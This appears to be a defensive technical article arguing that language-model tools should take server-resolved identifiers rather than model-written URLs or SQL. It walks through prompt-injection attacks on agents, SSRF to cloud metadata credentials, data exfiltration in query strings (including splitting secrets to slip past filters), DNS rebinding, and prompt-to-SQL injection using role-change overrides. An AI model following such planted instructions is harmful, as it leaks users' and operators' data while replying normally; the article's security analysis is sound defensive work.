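# Opaque resource identifiers in language model tools: resolving them on the server instead of accepting URLs or SQL

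## How a model's text becomes a request or a query

An opaque resource identifier is a short label, such as `doc_7`, that a developer gives a language model to use in place of a web address or a database query. The label means nothing by itself. Software outside the model (the server) looks it up, checks that the current user may access the resource, and builds the real request. Developers do this because a model that can act on other systems also reads a lot of text from strangers, and that text can change what the model writes.

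A language model only produces text. To let it look up an order or pay a refund, a developer gives it tools, which are named operations, each with a description of its arguments. The model writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and argument values, and ordinary software carries it out. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

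### One tool call, step by step

For example, an online shop's support staff might use an assistant of this kind to read documents (customers' letters, supplier manuals, the returns policy), run reports on orders and payments, and issue refunds. A clerk asks it whether the customer who wrote in about order 1182 paid twice.

The shop's application sends the model the clerk's question, some standing instructions and the list of tools. The model answers with a tool call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call has an id, which later matches the result to the call, a tool name, and an input object that holds the argument values. Suppose the model first calls a tool named `fetch_url` with the address of the customer's letter. The server fetches the letter, using its own login to the shop's file store, and returns the text under the same id. That text joins the conversation,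 the application sends the whole conversation to the model again, and the model writes its next call:

```
{
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "run_sql",
  "input": {
    "query": "SELECT amount, paid_on FROM payments WHERE order_id = 1182"
  }
}
```

The server runs the query and returns two rows. The model makes no more calls and generates a reply to the clerk confirming that the customer paid twice.

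The two argument values here are a URL and an SQL query. A URL specifies where software should send a request. In `https://files.shop.example/letters?order=1182`, `https` is the protocol and `files.shop.example` is the host, the machine that receives the request. `/letters` is the path on that host, and the part after the question mark, the query string, contains values sent with the request. Whoever writes the whole URL chooses both the recipient and some of the data it receives. SQL is the usual language for databases that store data in tables of rows and columns. The query above specifies two columns, a table, and a condition that the rows must meet. SQL can also combine tables and change or delete rows, within the permissions of the database login.

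Now consider who wrote what. The customer wrote the letter, and nobody at the shop vetted it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of such a system as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

The model $f$ draws its next action $a_t$ from a distribution that depends on the user's prompt $p$, the record $Tr_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and any stored memory $M_t$. The letter enters $Tr$ with the first result, so it cannot affect the first call. After that, it can affect which tool the model names, every argument value, how many calls the model makes, and what it tells the clerk. The letter cannot alter the list of tools, the server's code or logins, or the server's record of which clerk has signed in.

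Ordinary software is less prone to this problem. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional program's source code fixes which record it requests, so an attacker has to change the code or steal a login. With a model, the attacker may only need to put text where the model will read it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it. In the shop, the equivalent is a letter with a paragraph written to the assistant instead of the staff.

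The comparison in his title matters because many web developers make it. In SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, an attacker types something into a web form and the database reads part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with placeholders and supplies the values separately, and the database engine never interprets a value as an instruction, whatever it contains. This works because the engine distinguishes instructions from data.

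A language model receives instructions and data together as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and that they should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and use ordinary, deterministic code to limit what it can do.

Model developers put tags around the user's words, the tool results and the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give tool results no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a passage can outweigh its tags. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then put an entire conversation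 inside user tags, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with 85% probability, and as user text with 2%. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

The newest models are much better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* (2026), attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 acting as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These large improvements are a good reason to use the newer models.

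They are hard to base a security argument on, though. An attacker can write more than one letter, and the shop may not be running a flagship model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a sweep of 27 models in which the cheaper ones attempted the attacker's unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for the flagships. Resistance also changes from release to release. When Baig and colleagues disguised an injected request as a system directive, an earlier small GPT model obeyed it in all 18 trials, while three GPT-5.6 models obeyed it in none of 15.

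### The confused deputy

The phrase David C borrowed comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX, along with the billing records. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

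Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one to use. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. Tymshare's engineers tried a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write down.

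He preferred capabilities, which are references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Knowing the billing file's name would then not help the user, because a name alone would not grant access. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, adds two properties from the later theory: nobody can forge a capability, and a holder can derive a weaker one to pass on but never a stronger one.

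The shop's assistant is a deputy in Hardy's sense because it works with the shop's logins, which the customer who writes the letter does not have. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shows how such a confusion can spread from one agent to another. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not mention that the user authorized only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm who called it, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

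Baig and colleagues think, with good reason, that capabilities alone would not fix this. Hardy's remedy relies on a deputy that uses each capability for its proper purpose. The compiler could do that, since its code for writing statistics would always use the statistics capability. A model that holds references to two customers' letters chooses between them based on everything it has read, including what an attacker wrote. An opaque identifier, unlike a capability, should therefore name a resource without granting access to it, and the server should decide at every call whether this user may use the resource.

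### Older forms of the same idea

Operating systems have used labels like this for decades. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) gives the program a small integer, called a file descriptor, and keeps the real reference in a table that belongs to that process. Descriptor 3 can therefore refer to different files in different processes. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides with the same title as Hardy's paper, explains that a process cannot gain new access by guessing a number. It inherits a descriptor from the process that started it, or another process passes it one explicitly. In the slides' solution to Hardy's case, a launcher opens the debugging file with its own limited authority and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

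Web developers came to the idea because many sites put database keys directly in page URLs, where visitors could change them. In 2000, a user of an Australian Taxation Office site changed the company number in the URL and collected the details of around 17,000 companies. *Top 10 2007-Insecure Direct Object Reference* (2007), from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), recounts the case and recommends using an index or an "indirect reference map", so that the URL contains `file=1` instead of a file name.

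Three years later, OWASP's *Top 10 2010-A4-Insecure Direct Object References* (2010) made the advice more specific. If a user is allowed to see six resources, the page offers them as numbers 1 to 6, and the server maps each number back to a database key. The map belongs to one user or one session and contains only what that user is allowed to see. In the 2010 text's attack example, the vulnerable program uses a parameterised query, so the attacker cannot inject SQL. He sends another customer's account number instead, and the query returns that customer's account.

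OWASP also published code for this, the *AccessReferenceMap* interface. A developer adds a direct reference and gets back an indirect one, either a simple integer or a random string. Looking up an unknown value raises an access-control error, which, according to the documentation, developers should treat as a likely attack. Random strings are harder to guess than simple integers, but Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns against relying on that because identifiers leak, so the server still has to check permission on every access.

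### Two sets of tools for the same assistant

The shop could build its assistant either way. In one version, the model writes addresses and queries itself. In the other, the server has already given the model a short list, with entries such as "`doc_7`: customer's letter, order 1182" and "`rep_3`: payments for one order", and the model answers with a label from it. (The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, calls a server-issued label a handle.)

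| | The model writes the address or query | The model picks an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for reading | `fetch_url(url)` | `read_document(document_id)` |
| Argument for the letter | `https://files.shop.example/letters?order=1182` | `doc_7` |
| Tool for looking up data | `run_sql(query)` | `run_report(report_id, values)` |
| Arguments for the payments | `SELECT amount, paid_on FROM payments WHERE order_id = 1182` | `rep_3`, with the value 1182 |
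| What a planted instruction can ask for | Any address the server can reach, any query the database login permits | Any listed document or report, with any values the server accepts |

The clerk gets the same answer from both, but they differ in the last row. With identifiers, the model can choose only among things the server has listed. If a letter tells the assistant to contact a machine inside the shop's network, or to send customer data to an outside address in the query string, the model has no argument to put that address in. It also has no argument for a different query if a letter asks for one.

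The model's choice is still worth attacking, and an experiment by Baig and colleagues shows how much depends on the length of the list. They gave agents an account that could see three hotels' bookings and set them to work on one hotel. The booking tool took a hotel identifier, and the server checked, correctly, that the account could see that hotel. In 41 trials a normal-sounding request asked for another hotel's figures as well. The agents tried to fetch them in 26, and the server supplied them in all 26. The experimenters then removed the hotel identifier from the tool, so that the server took the hotel from the session. In 56 trials with the same request, the server accepted no call for another hotel, because the tool offered no way to make one. (Twelve of those trials still leaked data by a route outside the tool, which the test setup had left open.)

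The identifier in the first arrangement was valid and the check behind it worked, but the set of permitted values was wider than the task required. This suggests that the shop's list should hold only the documents for the case the clerk has open, not the thousands of others the clerk could read. If the session already determines which resource to use, the tool needs no identifier.

The `values` argument can't be trusted either. The order number 1182 is the kind of direct reference OWASP warned about, and a planted instruction can make the model change it to 1183. The risk is greater with refunds, because their values include an amount of money. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between which tools a model can see and whether a particular call, with its values, is allowed for a given user. He examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers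 use to connect models to tools. He found that all three let a developer limit which tools are available, but none by default checks the values in a call against an authorization policy before running it. A shop that builds on them has to write that check itself.

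## What goes wrong when the model writes the URL

A tool such as `fetch_url` sends a request from the server to whatever address the model writes. An attacker who can influence that address can attempt server-side request forgery (SSRF) or data exfiltration. In SSRF, the address points to an internal target, usually a machine that the server can reach but the attacker can't. In exfiltration, the address belongs to a machine the attacker controls, and its path or query string contains private data. A defence against one attack may not stop the other. For example, a rule that blocks internal addresses still allows requests to the attacker's public website.

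### Addresses that point inward

Many internal services accept requests without a login because whoever set them up assumed that only trusted machines could connect. This may be true of an admin page on an office network or a program that accepts connections only from its own machine (`localhost`).

The most valuable target is often the cloud provider's metadata service, which a rented machine on AWS reaches at 169.254.169.254. Wiz's *IMDS Abused* explains that the service lets applications request temporary credentials, so developers don't have to store permanent ones on the machine. In the older version of the service, IMDSv1, a plain HTTP request is enough to get the temporary credentials.

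Suppose the shop's server runs on such a machine. An attack could go as follows:

1. A customer sends a letter containing a paragraph addressed to the assistant, which tells it to open a second address, supposedly an attachment.
2. A clerk asks about the order, and the model calls `fetch_url` to read the letter.
3. The model writes another `fetch_url` call, this time with the metadata service's address.
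4. The server sends the request. The metadata service receives it from the machine it exists to serve, and returns credentials.
5. The server adds the reply to the conversation as a tool result.

The credentials are now in the conversation, but the customer still needs a way to get them out. Another call to the same tool may provide one. This is easier for an attacker who can call the server directly, because he receives the tool result himself.

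Security research covers both routes, but a given report may assume only one. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of internet-facing servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers attackers who connect to the server themselves and leaves out documents that cause a model to misuse its tools. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only some text that an agent processes. The agent then picks a tool, fills in arguments of the right type, and passes the attacker's value to the server.

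### Addresses that point outward

Exfiltration doesn't require an internal service. In this version, the letter tells the assistant to confirm receipt at a web address and to append the details of recent payments. The model writes a URL with the attacker's host and puts the payments in the query string. The server sends the request, and the attacker's machine logs the URL, as web servers normally do, so the attacker has the data even if his machine returns an error page. The clerk still gets a correct answer about order 1182.

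`fetch_url` can send data as well as read it, though developers tend to think of it as a tool for reading. The model can put up to a few thousand characters of anything in the conversation into the address, including the results of earlier reports and the application's standing instructions.

Attackers can sometimes steal data through a URL without using a tool. The programmer Simon Willison relays a report about Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which planted instructions cause the model to include an image link in its reply, with data in the link's address. When the interface loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker. Google classified the behaviour as intended. An application that displays a model's replies therefore needs to restrict which images it loads, even if its tools are carefully designed.

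### Flaws in published MCP servers

Microsoft's MarkItDown server has a tool, `convert_to_markdown`, that converts documents into Markdown. In January 2026, the security firm BlueRock reported that the tool would fetch any address it received. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, this could expose the credentials of an AWS machine with IMDSv1 and let an attacker take over a cloud account. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* adds that the tool accepted `file://` addresses, which refer to files on the server's disk.

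Microsoft replied that the scenario doesn't create significant risk, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature outside its intended design. That's a fair answer when someone types an address into a converter on their own laptop, but not when an agent uses the converter, because the model writes the address, possibly after reading a stranger's text, and the user may never see it.

Bishop Fox recommends running the server only on `localhost`, since the server has no login. This keeps other machines out, but other programs on the same machine can still connect. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* describes how any malicious local program could use the running service to read SSH keys and cloud credentials. Microsoft itself (2026) warned in a post about its prototyping tool AutoGen Studio that once an agent can both browse the web and communicate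 with privileged local services, "localhost stops being a trust boundary".

The mcp-atlassian server, which connects assistants to Atlassian's issue tracker and wiki, instead took the address for its requests from two HTTP headers (extra fields that accompany a request). It had over 4 million downloads when researchers disclosed the flaw in February 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026) reports that anyone who could reach the server could set these headers without logging in. (A CVE number identifies a publicly catalogued flaw.) By default, anyone on the same network could reach it. *MCPwnfluence*, by Pluto Security, whose researchers found the flaw, combines it with a second one that let an attacker write files anywhere on a developer's laptop and so run code there.

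The MCP server for Grafana, a monitoring product, had two similar flaws. In July 2026, Grafana (2026) disclosed that a header could make the server send its own access token to an attacker's address. In August, Grafana (2026) disclosed a flaw, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, that let someone who could call one of the tools choose the destination, method, path and body of a request and read the response.

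Pillar Security tested the August flaw against a setup that imitated IMDSv2, the newer AWS metadata service. IMDSv2 requires a client to obtain a session token with a PUT request before requesting credentials, so tools that can only fetch pages cannot get them. The flaw let the caller control the method and headers, so the researchers obtained a token and then retrieved the test credentials. They note that not every Grafana deployment could reach a metadata service.

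GitLab points out that analyzing the tools' code could not reveal the mcp-atlassian flaw, because it was in the layer that handles HTTP. A developer could remove every URL from the tool arguments and still have this problem. The server has to build its destinations from its own configuration and not take them from any part of the caller's request.

Other recent flaws did involve tool arguments:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a tool named `get-html-skeleton`. It checked that the address started with `http` or `https` and had valid syntax, then fetched the page and returned it. The maintainers fixed this by removing the tool.
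- SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54549* covers an advertising server, meta-ads-mcp, whose image upload tool fetched an image from any address. The server checked the caller's Meta login only after the download, so a made-up token was enough.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) covers mcp-markdownify-server and describes the route through the model explicitly: a crafted prompt can make three of its tools request addresses the attacker chose and read the responses.

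These reports describe what researchers found, and mostly don't show that anyone attacked a real system this way. But attackers do exploit SSRF in other software that fetches addresses from its input. Wiz's researchers found attackers exploiting it in the document converter pandoc and the database ClickHouse, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

The most common figure for how widespread the problem is comes from BlueRock's *MCP Trust Registry*, which reports a scan of more than 7,500 public MCP servers and gives 36.7% of them, or roughly 2,750, as vulnerable to SSRF. The registry describes its evaluations as "code-level", so the figure is best read as the share of servers whose code appears to allow SSRF, not the share on which someone reached an internal address. The page also reports critical vulnerabilities in 9.2% of servers and then calls nearly one in ten "compromised",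 although a server can be vulnerable without having been compromised.

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, analyzed over 19,000 MCP server repositories and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI system had identified were exploitable. Their method differs from BlueRock's, so the two percentages can't be multiplied, but the finding is still a reason to treat BlueRock's 36.7% as an upper estimate of exposure.

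### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured exfiltration by recording network traffic. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, with a tool for making web requests. In every run, the user asked it to summarize a web page. The application automatically fetched the page and added its text to the conversation, which also contained a secret such as an API key (a password that software uses). The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine connectivity check, to send the secret to a server that would collect it.

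The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the model to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. At least one request reached the collecting server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked normal. A filter that inspects only the model's replies would have missed these attacks, because the data left through a tool call. The location of the instruction made little difference when the model sent the secret in one piece, and redirects made almost none.

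Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable and harder to detect. At least one request got out in 238 of 240 runs when the model sent the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to split it, including runs where only some of the pieces arrived. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognizable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. A four-character fragment looks much like ordinary usage statistics, so a filter that examines requests one at a time may miss it.

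The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs of the easiest version of the attack, which puts the instruction in the page body and sends the secret whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
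| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter on raw IP addresses, suspicious domain endings and words in the path | 83% | 0% |
| Filter on words such as "password" in the URL | 23% | 0% |
| Filter on random-looking values in the URL | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the easiest to interpret. The agent attempted the attack every time, and ordinary code blocked it every time because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. The result in the next row is less impressive than it looks, because the filter that Lan and colleagues call "redirect detection" matched features such as the word "collect" in a path, and an attacker can choose another word.

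The last two rows are hard to explain. These filters inspect a URL after the model has written it, so they shouldn't reduce how often the model tries to leak the secret. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret and so didn't trigger the word filter, but those requests should then have got through and counted as leaks. It would not be safe to rely on either number.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view and the standing instructions, though minimal, spelled out the format for tool calls. They also tested only one small model, so the 88% is a poor guide to how often a current flagship model would leak data. They suggest that more capable models might be easier to exploit because they follow instructions more faithfully, but the results for Opus 5 in the previous section suggest the opposite.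 The comparison between defences does carry over to stronger models, because an allowlist works the same way whichever model wrote the URL.

### Why checks on an address fail

A developer who keeps `fetch_url` will usually add code that checks each URL before the server uses it. The code has to extract the host from the URL, decide whether that host is acceptable, and make sure the request goes there. Published vulnerabilities include mistakes at each of these steps.

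Some URL checks match text too loosely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept a list of trusted domains that it could fetch from without asking the user. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), Claude Code tested only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker could register a longer domain that began with the same characters, and the agent would treat it as trusted.

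Domain names can also contain look-alike letters from other alphabets. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" on most screens, so a person approving an address probably won't notice the difference, although an exact comparison in code will detect it.

A URL can include optional parts, such as a user name before the host, and the libraries that split URLs into their parts differ in how they handle unusual or malformed combinations. If the check uses one library and the code that sends the request uses another, the two can extract different hosts from the same string.

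A simpler mistake affected mcp-fetch-server, a package for fetching web pages. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) reports that the code passed the whole URL, instead of the host name, to the function that detects private IP addresses. The function didn't recognize private addresses in that form, so the package failed to block them. A single test with an internal address would have revealed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-65513 and fixed in version 1.1.0.

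Even a working check needs a complete list of what to block. The official MCP Registry, a public directory of servers, refused to connect to private addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) describes how the registry's list missed several kinds of IPv6 address, including some that contain an IPv4 address. An attacker could use these to refer to an internal machine without being blocked.

Before software connects to a host, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the host's IP address, and whoever owns the domain controls the answer. In DNS rebinding, as *MCP-38* (2026) defines it, the answer changes between the check and the request. Researchers used this to get around the first fix for mcp-atlassian. The new code looked up the host and confirmed that its address was public, but then passed the original host name to the code that sends requests, which looked it up again. GitLab's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q*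 (2026) explains that an attacker's domain could return a public address the first time and the metadata service's address the second. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.22.0. The general remedy is to look up the name once and connect to the address that passed the check.

Redirects have a similar effect. A web server can answer a request with another address, which many HTTP libraries follow automatically. The meta-ads-mcp upload tool followed redirects, so a public address could lead it to an internal one. Bishop Fox describes the same weakness in the plugin downloader of OpenClaw, an agent program. Checking only the first address doesn't prevent this, so the server has to check the target of every redirect or refuse to follow redirects.

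A developer could get all of these SSRF details right and still not prevent exfiltration, because the attacker's machine has an ordinary public address and a valid domain name.

### What allowlists and network rules can do

The best argument for keeping URLs is that developers already know how to restrict them. Bishop Fox recommends a list of permitted domains, with checks after the DNS lookup and after every redirect. It also recommends running the server in a part of the network with no route to internal services, so that requests can't reach those services even if the address checks fail.

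A strict allowlist addresses both harms, and it stopped every attempt in the Silent Egress experiment. But according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-27826*, the allowlist that mcp-atlassian added is optional and is commented out in the example configuration.

An allowlist also permits every URL on the domains it contains. Lan and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to take over a permitted site, or find a page on it that redirects visitors elsewhere. Some permitted sites let anyone create an account and read data that others send to that account. Developers can tighten the rule by admitting only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, which matters most for agents that browse the open web.

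For the shop's letters, the allowlist would contain one host, `files.shop.example`. This stops the model from contacting the metadata service or an outsider's website. It doesn't stop a planted instruction from changing `order=1182` to `order=1183`, because both addresses are on the permitted host and the server fetches both with the shop's login. To prevent that, the server has to work out which letter the address refers to and whether this clerk may read it. Those checks are most of what a resolver does, and the server also has to parse a URL that the model didn't need to write.

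Network rules are still worth having after the shop switches to identifiers, because the resolver also sends requests. A developer may register a wrong address, or a supplier's site may start redirecting somewhere unexpected. Identifiers also make the rules easier to write, because developers know in advance every host the server should contact.

### What to look for in a review

A reviewer can find many of these problems by reading the tool definitions. The following are signs of trouble:

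- An argument with a name like `url`, `uri`, `endpoint`, `webhook` or `image_url` that accepts any string.
- A description that is narrower than what the code accepts. Tenable found this in the Microsoft Learn MCP server, where the description referred to official documentation pages but the tool accepted other hosts.
- A tool that returns the full text of whatever it fetched, so that an inward request also reveals the answer.
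- Arguments that set the HTTP method, headers or body, since these can defeat protections such as IMDSv2.
- A tool that can contact outside hosts in the same session as tools that return private data.

A reviewer can't find flaws like those in mcp-atlassian and Grafana by reading the definitions. The reviewer has to find every place in the server's code that sends a request and trace where the host comes from.

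Each log entry should record the address the model wrote, the IP address the server connected to, and any redirects in between. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-19516* recommends comparing tool calls with their real destinations, raising an alert for internal or metadata addresses, and learning which destinations are normal for a server so that new ones stand out. For the shop, a request from the assistant's server to the metadata service deserves immediate attention unless the server's own software normally makes that request.

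Exfiltration is harder to spot in single entries. Long or random-looking values in a query string are suspicious, especially in a request to a host the server has never contacted. To catch a secret the model sent in pieces, the reviewer needs to group requests by session and host and look for a run of short, similar requests that the clerk's question doesn't explain.

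## What goes wrong when the model writes the SQL

A parameterised query protects the shop's web forms because a developer wrote the query text in advance and a visitor supplies only the value of `$1`:

```
SELECT amount, paid_on FROM payments WHERE order_id = $1
```

With the `run_sql` tool, the model writes the whole query, so there is no fixed part to protect. A request for every customer's payments reaches the database as an ordinary, well-formed query. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues point out in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* that tools that sanitize SQL can't flag such a query, because it has no template with values to fill in.

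The underlying vulnerability usually lies outside the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the model as a layer that carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts whatever it receives, in this case the database.

Developers have a good reason to accept SQL anyway. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that fixed queries force developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. If a clerk has an unusual question, there may be no fixed query that answers it, but a model that writes SQL can often answer it in seconds.

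### Where a harmful query comes from

A hostile user asks the assistant for something they shouldn't have. At the shop this could be a dishonest clerk, or any customer if the shop opens the assistant to the public. The usual weakness is a shared database account. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Agents Under Attack* that when every request goes through one account, the database can't distinguish between users, so a user can reach tables that their own account can't open. A patient user may also be able to work out private data from permitted queries. If the North has only one taxpayer, the user can ask for total tax in all regions, then for the total without the North, and subtract to find that person's tax.

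Hostile text can also be in the database already. Suppose a customer types an instruction to the assistant into the delivery notes of an order. The shop's web form stores the note with a parameterised query, so the database correctly treats it as data. Weeks later, a clerk runs a search that returns the note, and the model reads it. The clerk is honest and has permission to run searches, so checking who the clerk is won't reveal the problem.

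The third source is unintentional error. An `UPDATE` statement without a `WHERE` clause changes every row in the table, and a `SELECT` that omits a filter can return a believable but wrong total. Wang and colleagues give the example of a defect rate of 37 in 1,000, which some databases calculate as 0 because they drop the fraction when dividing whole numbers.

A correct query can also require far too much computation. In one test, an agent ran a query that paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table the same size, about 190 trillion pairs. The agent had no way to cancel a running query and stopped responding for 30 minutes. The testers had worded the request to provoke this, but a clerk who asks the assistant to compare every customer with every similar customer could cause much the same problem by accident.

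### The study that defined prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro and colleagues presented the first systematic study of prompt-to-SQL injection, which they define as a prompt injection that makes a model generate harmful SQL, at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025. They tested a job marketplace with a chatbot built on LangChain and GPT-3.5. The database had one table of users and one of job postings, and the chatbot's login could read and change everything. They tested one version that ran a single query per question and another that could run several, and repeated each attack 20 times.

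In tests with LangChain's default instructions, the chatbot ran whatever SQL the user requested, including the deletion of a table. When the instructions also prohibited changes to the database, a crude request to ignore that rule failed, but one that also gave the model a new role succeeded. Another rule told the model to return only the current user's records, and the server filled in that user's real ID. The attacker got around this rule by claiming to be someone else.

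The last two attacks used text stored in a job posting. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. The other made it replace a victim's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker reset the victim's password. The chatbot then ran a second query so that its reply looked normal.

The researchers repeated the attacks on seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Five of the seven were reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot. Every attack worked on all five, though GPT-4 needed the most elaborate prompts and one attack only partly worked on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Those two models changed the victim's email address but then revealed the change in the reply or got stuck repeating the update. The researchers thought this happened because the models had trouble following complicated instructions, not because they detected the attack.

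They also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. The analysts found a vulnerability in all five, but the design of two ruled out some attacks. Dataherald's code refused any query that would change data, so only the attack on the chatbot's answers worked. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, which made the two-step attack impossible. A small model that the researchers had trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11 of 23 cases.

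The study tested four defences:

- **Query checking** parses the SQL and admits only `SELECT` statements. It added 0.7 milliseconds per query.
- **Query rewriting** narrows each sensitive table to the rows the user may see. It added 1.87 milliseconds.
- **Preloading** puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model often has no need to query the database. It uses more tokens and suits only small amounts of data.
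- **A second model** reads the query results and stops the process if they seem to contain an attack. The paper gives an average of 0.43 seconds per check, although its total of 64 seconds for 60 prompts works out at just over one second.

| Attack | Success rate | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a table to be deleted | 100% | Query checking |
| User asks for records to be changed | 100% | Query checking |
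| User asks for the whole users table | 100% | Rewriting or preloading |
| User overcomes a rule against changes | 100% | Query checking |
| User overcomes a rule against reading others' data | 100% | Rewriting or preloading |
| Stored text falsifies an answer | 100% (one query), 60% (several) | Second model |
| Stored text changes a victim's email address | 100% (several queries only) | Query checking or second model |

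No single defence covers every case in the table. The false answer is the hardest for ordinary code to catch, because the model only runs a legitimate `SELECT` and the harm comes from the text it returns. Only the second model caught it. The paper's first recommendation to developers is to use parameterised queries or APIs rather than let the model write SQL directly.

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues maintain that position in *Words Become SQL* (2025), a later article for practitioners. They regard GPT-4's greater resistance as incidental, since determined attackers still succeeded, and conclude that controls outside the model "remain necessary" even after further training. They cite three CVEs, CVE-2024-36189, CVE-2024-8309 and CVE-2025-67509, as evidence that deployed frameworks have the problem. They also acknowledge that public reports of attackers destroying a customer's database this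 way are rare.

### Access rights in two MCP servers

Anthropic published a reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, with a read-only guarantee. For each call, the server ran the model's SQL in a new read-only transaction, then rolled the transaction back. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL rejects changes to data inside a read-only one.

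Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how a caller could escape the server's transaction. The library function that sent the SQL accepted several statements in one string. If the first statement ended the transaction, PostgreSQL ran the rest with all the login's permissions, and the server's later rollback could not undo them.

A login without write permission would have prevented the damage to the data, and Datadog recommends one in any case. But the server reused database connections between calls, so a caller could still change a connection's settings, for example by making the time limit for queries so short that other users' queries failed. Datadog's patch sends the model's SQL as a prepared statement, which helps because PostgreSQL accepts only one statement at a time in this form. Parameterised queries use the same mechanism, but the patch sends an empty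 list of values, so it does not separate values from query text. The patch also discards the connection after each call.

A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the package that developers download stayed unpatched. In August 2025 the package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

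Another case from 2025 involved Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. It was a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis, though people often call it a data leak, and it did not involve escaping any restriction. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer has reported a leak through MCP.

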